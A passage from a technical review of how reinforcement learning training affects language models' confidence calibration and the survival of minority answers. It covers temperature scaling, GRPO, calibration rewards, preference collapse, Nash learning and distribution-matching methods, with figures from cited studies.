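Researchers measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means the confidence is uninformative. Applying a temperature to a list of confidences doesn't change their order, so it can't improve AUROC. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that AUROC gets progressively worse under GRPO as accuracy improves. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*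 (2026) fitted a temperature to the confidences that a model trained on correctness rewards stated on medical exam questions. The best value was about 48, which compressed confidences of 50% to 100% into 50% to 62%. This improved the average confidence level but left the ranking unchanged, so it didn't help users decide which answers to trust.

Free text also poses a practical difficulty, because sampling at a temperature of 5.7 would flatten the choice of every token and produce gibberish. Milder corrections can work on short answers. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) fitted a single temperature for each of three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*. They grouped sampled answers by meaning and measured confidence in several ways, including agreement.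 The fitted temperatures gave better calibration than the usual fixed ones and also separated right answers from wrong ones better. This separation could improve because they applied the temperature before sampling, which changes how probability is divided among meanings.

A developer can also use a pretrained model to adjust a trained model's confidence, without labeled answers. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025), using Gemma 3 12B this way reduced the expected calibration error of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 0.21 to 0.07.

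### Calibration before and after training

In a well-known early example, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the probability GPT-4 gave to each answer letter with how often that letter was right, on part of a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The model was highly calibrated after pretraining and much less so after post-training. Post-training included reinforcement learning from human feedback, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect from that of other stages. The rewards came from human preferences and rules, not from an answer key.

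In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues drew 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and compared the share of the most common answer with its accuracy. They did this for more than 650 combinations of model, task and response style. Pretrained models that answered directly were nearly all well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters, while instruction-tuned models were often overconfident. Of three versions of Mistral 7B, the pretrained and supervised fine-tuned versions were better calibrated than the one further trained with DPO.

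Their explanation extends the 70/30 example to whole texts. If a model has 70% confidence on questions it gets right 60% of the time, lowering the probability of its most common answers would reduce log-loss. Pretraining should make this correction if the model can predict, before writing anything, how its answers will be distributed. That is hard when the answer depends on a long calculation. Pretrained models that reasoned through grade-school mathematics problems were underconfident, because their most common answer was nearly always right but made up only a modest share of the samples. In such cases, selection for correct answers should improve calibration at first, by raising agreement among samples toward accuracy.

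Yaldiz and colleagues compared log-loss training with GRPO on three Qwen3 models, using 500 examples per task. For the 8-billion-parameter model on commonsense questions, accuracy rose from 80.5% to 81.3% with log-loss training and to 83.8% with GRPO, while ECE fell from 0.17 to 0.06 with log-loss training and to 0.15 with GRPO. On content moderation, the two methods reached similar accuracy, 88.1% and 88.8%, but ECE was 0.04 after log-loss training and 0.11 after GRPO. GRPO's small improvements in ECE came mostly from higher accuracy, since the model still gave most of its answers a probability near 100%. These results fit the theory, but the models trained with GRPO also reasoned before answering and the others didn't, so the training objective may not explain the whole difference.

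Different measures of calibration can lead to opposite conclusions. Ma and colleagues found that GRPO raised the average confidence of Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024 from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Yet across five mathematics benchmarks, the ECE of its answer probabilities fell from 0.311 to 0.248, because accuracy rose by 11 points. They therefore also report a measure that counts only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, and this rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Both values are larger than the corresponding ECE, which is impossible under their definition of the measure. They must have calculated it differently, so the increase is hard to interpret. For stated confidence, both measures fell slightly.

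The main counterevidence comes from *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which compared six reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned models built on the same base models. In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model's stated confidence was better calibrated on every measure. On trivia questions, for example, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had an expected calibration error of 0.129, while a counterpart that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1 had an error of 0.042 and almost the same accuracy. Calibration improved steadily as the reasoning went on and worsened when the researchers removed passages in which the model explored alternatives or backtracked.

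This doesn't contradict the 70/30 example, which is about the distribution of answers rather than what the model writes about them. The comparison models had also had post-training, so the study measures the benefit of extended reasoning more than the effect of a correctness reward. The figures for two of the six reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, are identical in every column, so one set is probably a copying error.

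### Proper scoring rules

Developers can also reward calibration directly. A scoring rule gives a penalty based on the confidence c that a model states and on whether its answer turns out to be right. The rule is proper if the average penalty is lowest when c equals the true chance of being right. Log-loss is one example. Another is the Brier score, the squared difference between c and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance is a, the average Brier score is:

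a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = (c − a)² + a(1 − a)

The second term doesn't depend on c, so the best choice is c = a.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) introduces reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which subtracts the Brier score from the usual reward for correctness. When the stated confidence equals the probability a that the answer is right, the average reward is a − a(1 − a) = a². This increases with a, so the policy still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. In the 70/30 example, answering A earns 0.49 on average with 70% confidence and 0.40 with 100% confidence, while answering B with 30% confidence earns 0.09.

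Log-loss would not work in place of the Brier score because its penalty has no upper limit. An answer that is certainly wrong, stated with 0% confidence, would earn 0. An answer with an even chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so the policy would earn more by giving the certainly wrong answer. The same is true for any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that bounded proper scoring rules avoid this problem if the reward for correctness is large enough.

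They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs to create uncertainty. The table also gives averages over six other datasets. The classifier is a second model of the same size, trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right.

| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
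|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the correctness reward alone, ECE equaled the error rate on both sets of tasks, and AUROC was 0.50. The model evidently stated nearly 100% confidence in every answer. On HotpotQA, RLCR raised AUROC to 0.69 and lowered accuracy by about one point. In a second experiment, on mathematics, RLCR reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, and accuracy was 72.7% with RLCR and 72.9% without it.

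Most of the benefit came from the reward rather than from asking the model to consider its uncertainty. Telling the ordinary model to analyze its confidence in the same way lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while RLCR's model had an ECE of 0.09 even when it skipped the analysis. RLCR's model was still overconfident on unfamiliar tasks, where its confidences in contradictory answers sometimes added up to more than 100%.

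In the same experiments, adjusting the temperature might have been enough on HotpotQA. The ordinary model's answer probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72, better than RLCR's stated confidence, but an ECE of 0.36, so they ranked the answers reasonably well and mainly needed rescaling. On mathematics their AUROC was 0.52, which means they barely separated correct answers from incorrect ones, and rescaling would not fix that.

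### Accuracy costs and normalization

Ma and colleagues argue that combining correctness and calibration in one reward makes the two gradients conflict. If a model is overconfident and its more confident outputs are more often right, updates that raise accuracy also raise confidence, while calibration requires lowering it. In their tests on AIME 2024, RLCR was right 32.8% of the time and GRPO 40.0%. Their method applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and the calibration reward only to the tokens that state a confidence. Across five benchmarks, it reached 60.8% accuracy with an expected calibration error of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR.

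How much RLCR itself lowers accuracy is less clear. GRPO averaged 60.4% when the model only had to answer, but 57.4% when it also had to state a confidence. The second figure is the fairer comparison because RLCR's model always states a confidence, and RLCR scored less than one point below it. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) trained a confidence estimate by ordinary gradient descent instead of rewarding sampled statements of confidence, and reports that accuracy and calibration improved together in mathematics and programming.

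A reward for calibration can also fail when a model's stated confidences vary too little. Selection acts only on the confidences the model samples, so if the model nearly always writes 95%, there are few alternatives to reinforce. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses this with a round of supervised training that spreads out the stated confidences before reinforcement learning begins. This improved calibration across 16 benchmarks and several training methods.

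GRPO's division by the standard deviation can make a model miscalibrated even when the reward is a proper scoring rule. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether switching off a gene would have a strong effect on a cell, with log-likelihood as the reward. GRPO gave an ECE of 0.29. Without the division it gave 0.04, as did PPO and one other algorithm. In a simpler simulation, GRPO pushed every prediction to the most extreme value available.

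Suppose an event happens 70% of the time and the sampled predictions cluster around 70%. A slightly higher prediction gains reward at a rate of 1/0.7 when the event happens and loses it at a rate of 1/0.3 when it doesn't. Weighted by how often each occurs, the two effects cancel, so 70% is stable. But every prediction in a group is scored against the same outcome, so the standard deviation of the group's rewards is proportional to the rate for that outcome. Dividing by it makes the gain and the loss equal in size. The average push is then upward and proportional to 0.7 − 0.3, the same gap that drives A to 100% under a reward for correctness.

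### Calibrated statements from a collapsed policy

RLCR corrects the model's stated confidence but not the distribution of its answers. In the 70/30 example, A has an expected reward of 0.49 and B has 0.09 when both are given with calibrated confidence, so selection still removes B. The trained policy always answers A and always states 70%. That stated confidence is calibrated, but the model's samples agree 100% of the time, which overstates its accuracy by 30 points. A user learns that A may be wrong but doesn't learn that B is the alternative.

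Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, found a similar combination in a language model trained on DDXPlus, a set of medical cases that each have several plausible diagnoses. With RLCR, the ECE of stated confidence was 0.02, compared with 0.34 for the correctness reward alone. But three samples for the same patient were less varied, with a diversity score of 0.50 instead of 0.62, where 1 means that all three diagnoses differ. On their version of HotpotQA, RLCR's samples were slightly more varied than the ordinary model's, so a calibration reward doesn't consistently reduce variety, though it isn't designed to preserve it.

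Their remedy is to have the model list three different answers in one response, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier score. On DDXPlus, the lists contained more correct diagnoses than three separate samples from RLCR, and the first diagnosis had an ECE of 0.01. However, the first diagnosis was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for RLCR's single answers. On HotpotQA, where each question has one right answer, the ECE of the first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for single-answer RLCR. The model tended to make its three confidences add up to 100% even when none of the answers was likely to be right.

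## What selection does to minority views

On many questions, people disagree about which answer is better, and no automatic check can settle the disagreement. A reward model turns this disagreement into a difference in reward, which training treats the same way as a difference in correctness. The less popular answer therefore loses probability even if nothing is wrong with it. Whether that is a problem depends on what a model should do when people disagree.

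### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways for a model to be pluralistic:

- Overton pluralism means presenting all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it.
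- Steerable pluralism means faithfully reflecting a particular perspective, such as a culture or a school of thought, when a user asks for it.
- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population gives it.

Suppose a model always gives the same answer to "Should voting be compulsory?" Its policy for that prompt has completely collapsed, but the model still satisfies Overton pluralism if the answer explains the main positions. A model that argues for compulsory voting in half its samples and against it in the other half has a more varied policy, but each user sees only one side. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports the view that Overton pluralism is compatible with current training because long answers usually include several perspectives. Selection can even favor such answers, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement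 Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a single small model to give them.

Collapse on one prompt is also compatible with steerable pluralism. "Answer as a libertarian" and "answer as a socialist" create different prompts, each with its own distribution over answers, so the model can give one fixed answer to each as long as the two answers differ. But because the prompts share parameters, training that favors one perspective on ordinary prompts may also weaken the model's response to instructions that ask for another.

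Unless the population is unanimous, collapse always violates distributional pluralism, but it doesn't always violate the other kinds of pluralism. Distributional pluralism can also conflict with Overton pluralism, because a model that always gives a balanced overview doesn't match a population in which most people take a side.

### How a 60% majority gets 98% of the answers

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. In the Bradley-Terry model, the softmax of the two rewards must give A 60%, so the reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or 0.405. If the reference model gives both answers the same probability, the KL-penalized optimum has odds of:

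p(A)/p(B) = exp(0.405/beta) = 1.5^(1/beta)

With a beta of 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and A gets 60%. With a beta of 0.1, they are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and A gets 98%.

| Raters who prefer A | A's probability, beta = 1 | A's probability, beta = 0.1 | A's probability, beta = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | above 99.9% |
| 90% | 90% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |

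Any beta below 1 exaggerates the majority, and a small enough beta turns a nearly even split into near unanimity. If the split is exactly even, the rewards are equal, but the plain policy gradient still amplifies whichever view the model expressed more often before training.

The reward gap also doesn't show what kind of disagreement produced it. Perhaps 60% of people always prefer A and 40% always prefer B, or perhaps everyone is undecided and picks A 60% of the time. Comparisons from either population would lead to the same rewards, but only the first contains a minority that training could neglect.

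### Preference collapse and the matching regularizer

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for training that virtually disregards minority preferences. They emphasize the role of the reference model rather than a small beta. Even when beta is 1, the optimum multiplies the raters' odds by the reference model's odds. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, but the reference model gives A 10% and B 90%, the odds of A become 1.5 × 1/9, or 1 to 6, so A gets only 14%. The optimum reproduces the raters' preferences for every pair of answers only if beta is 1 and the reference model gives every answer the same probability, which no real language model does.

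They solve this by replacing the KL penalty with a bonus of −ln p(i) for each output. This is an entropy bonus with tau equal to 1, the value that fits the scale of Bradley-Terry rewards, so A gets 60%. They show that, apart from terms that don't affect the result, no other bonus that depends only on an output's probability achieves the match.

An entropy bonus this large would exceed the error threshold, so most of the probability would go to nonsensical text. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the matching bonus only where the reference model's probability is above a chosen level, and keep the KL penalty elsewhere.

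They tested this version by comparing the trained model's relative probabilities for pairs of responses with the reward model's preferences. The average divergence was 29% lower than under ordinary training for Llama-2-7B (1.57 instead of 2.23) and 41% lower for the smaller OPT-1.3B (0.68 instead of 1.16). In the Llama runs with a beta of 0.1, the average response grew from 131 tokens to between 207 and 256, probably because a longer text has a lower probability and so receives a larger bonus.

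These results show better agreement with a reward model, which may misrepresent people. The measure also compares texts rather than views. Xiao and colleagues found that the reference model often assigned a much higher probability to one of two random responses than to the other, which they suspect is due to differences in length. A long response and a short one can express the same opinion, so a large difference in probability between them doesn't show that a minority view has disappeared.

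The matching target has a similar weakness. If view A can be written in two equally good ways and view B in only one, the policy produces the three texts in the ratio 1.5 to 1.5 to 1. It therefore expresses view A 75% of the time, although only 60% of raters prefer it.

### Rewarding answers that beat the model's own

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a preference model, which estimates the chance P(i,j) that a randomly chosen person prefers answer i to answer j. In the simplest version of their method, an answer's reward is its chance of being preferred to another answer from the same policy. Every comparison has one winner and one loser, so the average reward is always one half, and the replicator equation becomes:

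dp(i)/dt = p(i) [Σ p(j) P(i,j) − ½]

Fitness now depends on which other answers are common, but that doesn't necessarily help a minority view. In the 60/40 example, A's chance of winning is 0.1 higher than B's at every mixture of the two, so B still disappears. With an even reference model and a beta of 0.1, A gets 73% instead of 98%. The improvement comes only from the smaller reward gap, 0.1 instead of 0.405, and a larger beta would have the same effect under the ordinary reward.

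With more than two answers, the outcome depends on whether there is a Condorcet winner, an answer that a majority prefers to each of the others. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (Brandl and Brandt, 2021) gives an example with 900 voters and three options. Option 1 is the first choice of 600 voters and the last choice of the other 300. It beats each of the other options by two to one, so it has all the probability at equilibrium, and a third of the voters always get the option they like least.

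*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that changing how much each win counts rarely alters this outcome. A Condorcet winner still receives all the probability, whether its majorities are 51% or 90%, as long as the payoff for a tie is no more than the payoff for majority support and greater than the payoff for minority support.

A mixture can survive if the majorities form a cycle. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three answers in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No answer beats both of the others, and the equilibrium gives each a third of the probability. Voting theorists call this equilibrium a maximal lottery, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) recommends it as a target for training language models.

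Munos and colleagues use a cycle of preferences to show how unstable reward maximization can be. In their example, one group prefers answer 2 to answer 1, another prefers 1 to 3, and another prefers 3 to 2, while each group is indifferent about the other pairs. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of people, maximizing a fitted reward gives answer 1 every time. The equilibrium gives answers 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30%. If the first group grows to slightly more than a third, the reward-maximizing policy switches entirely to answer 2, while the equilibrium moves by only a few points.

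### Whether training reaches the mixture

Training may not end at a mixed equilibrium even when one exists. Boone and Piliouras (2019) prove in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann* that in games of this kind the replicator equation never settles if the equilibrium includes every answer. In the cycle of A, B and C, the product of the three probabilities stays constant. A policy that starts at 60%, 30% and 10% therefore keeps circling, and each answer's probability swings between about 9% and 67%.

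The plain policy gradient circles too. It conserves the sum of exp(−z(i)) over the three answers instead of the product of their probabilities.

*Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (2020) shows for a related class of games that the average over time approaches the equilibrium, but a developer releases the policy from a single moment. With steps of finite size, algorithms such as multiplicative weights spiral outward until one answer at a time has nearly all the probability. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* explains that a KL penalty gives the game a unique equilibrium. Under the replicator equation, the penalty also damps the cycling so that the policy can settle.

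Sampling noise also threatens minority views. Brandl and Brandt describe an urn of balls labeled with the options. In each round, a random voter draws two balls and relabels the one they like less to match the other. Without random relabeling, this process eventually eliminates every option but one, even when the majorities form a cycle. If a ball occasionally receives a random label, which they call mutation, and the urn is large enough, the shares of the labels stay close to the maximal lottery most of the time.

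The maximal lottery also avoids the problem with multiple wordings. If A is split into two equivalent texts, they share A's third of the probability, and B and C still get a third each.

However, preference games have two serious limits as a way to represent minorities. Condorcet winners are common in real elections, as Brandl and Brandt note, so many questions would still end with a single answer. Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth payoff based on pairwise preferences can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches a chosen distribution of views, even if people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

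A balanced answer can be the Condorcet winner. Suppose 60% of raters hold view A, 40% hold view B, and a balanced answer describes both. If everyone likes their own view best and the balanced answer second, A beats the balanced answer by 60% to 40% and takes over. But if a quarter of A's supporters prefer the balanced answer to A, it beats A by 55% to 45% and B by 60% to 40%. Selection then produces Overton pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues warn that raters tend to prefer assertive answers, which makes this outcome less likely.

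### Opinions before and after alignment

Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to survey questions with those of people in the United States, Japan and Germany. They measured the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they overlap less. For Google's Gemma 7B, the distance from American respondents rose from 0.36 before alignment to 0.52 after. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, it rose from 0.37 to 0.53. The distance between Japanese and American respondents was 0.26, so both aligned models were about twice as far from American respondents as Japanese respondents were.

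The same pattern appeared in every comparison on these questions. On a personality test, the one exception was GPT-3, whose alignment history is uncertain. The comparison doesn't isolate reinforcement learning, because the aligned models include Alpaca, which had only supervised fine-tuning.

*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) tested whether simulated people differ from one another as real people do. Models were asked which color they associate with each of 199 words, twice for each of 150 simulated people. Real people's answers differ more from other people's answers than from their own earlier ones. A measure of that difference averaged 15.82 for people, and every model scored far lower. Alignment lowered the models' scores by a further 0.5 on average.

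They also asked people and models which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third, and estimated the chance that a population holds more than one concept of each. For people, the chance was 43% for animals and 69% for politicians. Alignment lowered the chance for models by about 8 percentage points, and most models showed no more disagreement about politicians than about animals.

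The study covers only models with 7 billion parameters, and it provides little evidence about policy gradients. It includes one model trained on human feedback with PPO, but the unaligned counterpart gave too many invalid responses for a comparison. Most of the remaining pairs test DPO on preferences generated by another model.

Changing the prompt affected the variety of the models' color associations more than changing the temperature did. Murthy and colleagues report that putting unrelated or scrambled text before the question increased variety more than putting a description of a person's age, race, home town and job there. That is a poor sign for steerable pluralism, because the extra variation didn't come from the models taking up different perspectives.

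### Metaphors and stories

For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave 25 models 100 requests with no single right answer and sampled 50 responses to each request from each model. They measured similarity with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to a request exceeded 0.8. Responses from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same developer wrote an identical motto for a social media page. If different models' responses are this similar, users can't recover much variety by switching between models.

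*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these figures lack a suitable baseline. Jiang and colleagues used randomly paired responses, which have a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, as a reference, but those pairs mostly answer different requests. Among responses that answer the same request with different ideas, between 20% and 32% of pairs exceed 0.8. The original pairs exceed it two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Without human answers to the same requests, nobody can tell how unusual that excess is.

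They also reexamined the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two main groups of responses, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In 750 new responses from 15 models, 80.5% used a river, 13.6% used a weaver, and many other images appeared occasionally. The effective number of images was 6.2, but it fell to 1.9 when the 132 responses that listed several metaphors were excluded. Much of the variety was therefore within individual answers, which is the kind of variety Overton pluralism describes.

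Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased measured diversity, which suggests that training had suppressed the alternatives without removing them.

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal and Hatzel, 2026) compares stories by ten models with stories people wrote in response to prompts on Reddit. The models' stories were consistently more alike than the human ones. Raising the temperature or telling the models to avoid certain content did little to change this.

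*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) finds that 88.3% of 20,000 stories from four models contain at least one of 11 words, which include character names, places and professions. Only 3.9% of the stories in the post-training data for one of the models, OLMo 3, contain any of these words, so imitation of that data can't explain the pattern. Amplification of a small initial preference could explain it, but the study didn't test this. It suggests instead that models learn to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content.

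Similar model outputs can also make people's writing more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reviews controlled experiments in which access to a model's ideas improved individual stories but made them more similar to one another. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) warns of cultural "lock-in", in which models reinforce their own earlier tendencies. If later models learn from this more uniform text, their reference distributions will be narrower before reinforcement learning begins.

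Not all of the change is due to language models. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) tested how well classifiers can identify scientific authors' native languages from their English. Performance fell by 10 to 12 percentage points over the period studied, but the largest drop came before modern chatbots, around the time neural machine translation spread. The later decline wasn't statistically significant.

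### Training toward a distribution

The most direct way to match a population is to train on samples of its answers. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) does this with more than 90 tasks, including survey responses, personal preferences and random draws. Each training example describes a task and lists several outputs in random order, such as one person's answers to a series of questions. The model learns to predict these outputs with ordinary log-loss, which raises the probability of a view when the model gives it too rarely.

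They compared the result with the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of three models. The table gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence (the square of the distance used above) between each model's answers and people's answers to international opinion surveys.

| Model | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
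| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

Across seven datasets, Spectrum Tuning matched people's answers better than the pretrained model in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in one. Most of its advantage over instruction-tuned models therefore comes from keeping the pretrained model's calibration.

Instruction tuning also made models less steerable. On tasks where a model must adapt to examples, such as predicting a person's next answer from earlier ones, instruction-tuned models were significantly less accurate than pretrained ones in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in seven. Models trained with Spectrum Tuning usually matched the pretrained ones. On 22 tasks with many correct answers, 100 samples from Gemma contained an average of 40.5 distinct valid answers with Spectrum Tuning and 6.2 without it.

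Models trained this way are about as capable as pretrained models and generally worse than instruction-tuned ones. They often ignore requirements such as "in five words".

In one variant, the team began with instruction-tuned models instead of pretrained ones. The average divergence from the target distributions fell from 0.228 to 0.069, the same as with the standard method. Instruction tuning evidently hadn't destroyed the models' ability to represent a range of answers. A developer could restore that range later, although further reinforcement learning might narrow it again.

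Creative work often has no population to match. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) instead rewards groups of stories for varying in genre, style, tone and names while keeping basic quality. This method resembles the set-based rewards for mathematics, except that the developer chooses which differences count.

### When a minority answer should lose

A minority answer to a factual question may be wrong. If 5% of a population believes a false claim about a medicine, a model that matches the population will repeat the claim in 5% of its answers on the subject. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that distributional pluralism reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their frequency. Overton pluralism can also fail, by presenting a discredited claim as one side of an open debate. In these cases, training should concentrate probability on the correct answer. It should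 also concentrate probability on refusing dangerous requests, because one unsafe answer in a hundred may be too many.

Concentration can also be reasonable when no answer is wrong. If 60% of users prefer A, the rest prefer B, and the model can't tell users apart, always answering A gives 60% of them the answer they prefer. Matching the population, by answering A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, gives only 52% of them the answer they prefer. Matching is useful for simulating a survey, but a person asking for advice gains little from a randomly chosen opinion. A model that asks what the user values, or explains both views, could serve nearly everyone.

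The comparison with voting has a limit. A community that must choose one law leaves some people dissatisfied, and majority rule is a common way to decide whom. But a language model can give different people different answers, so it seldom has to impose the majority's choice on everyone.

The equations have no term that separates a mistake from an unpopular value, so a false medical claim and a minority view on compulsory voting decline at the same rate if they have the same starting probability and the same reward disadvantage. People have to make that distinction when they choose the raters, the population to match, or the range of answers that count as reasonable. Those choices can exclude a minority that later turns out to be right.
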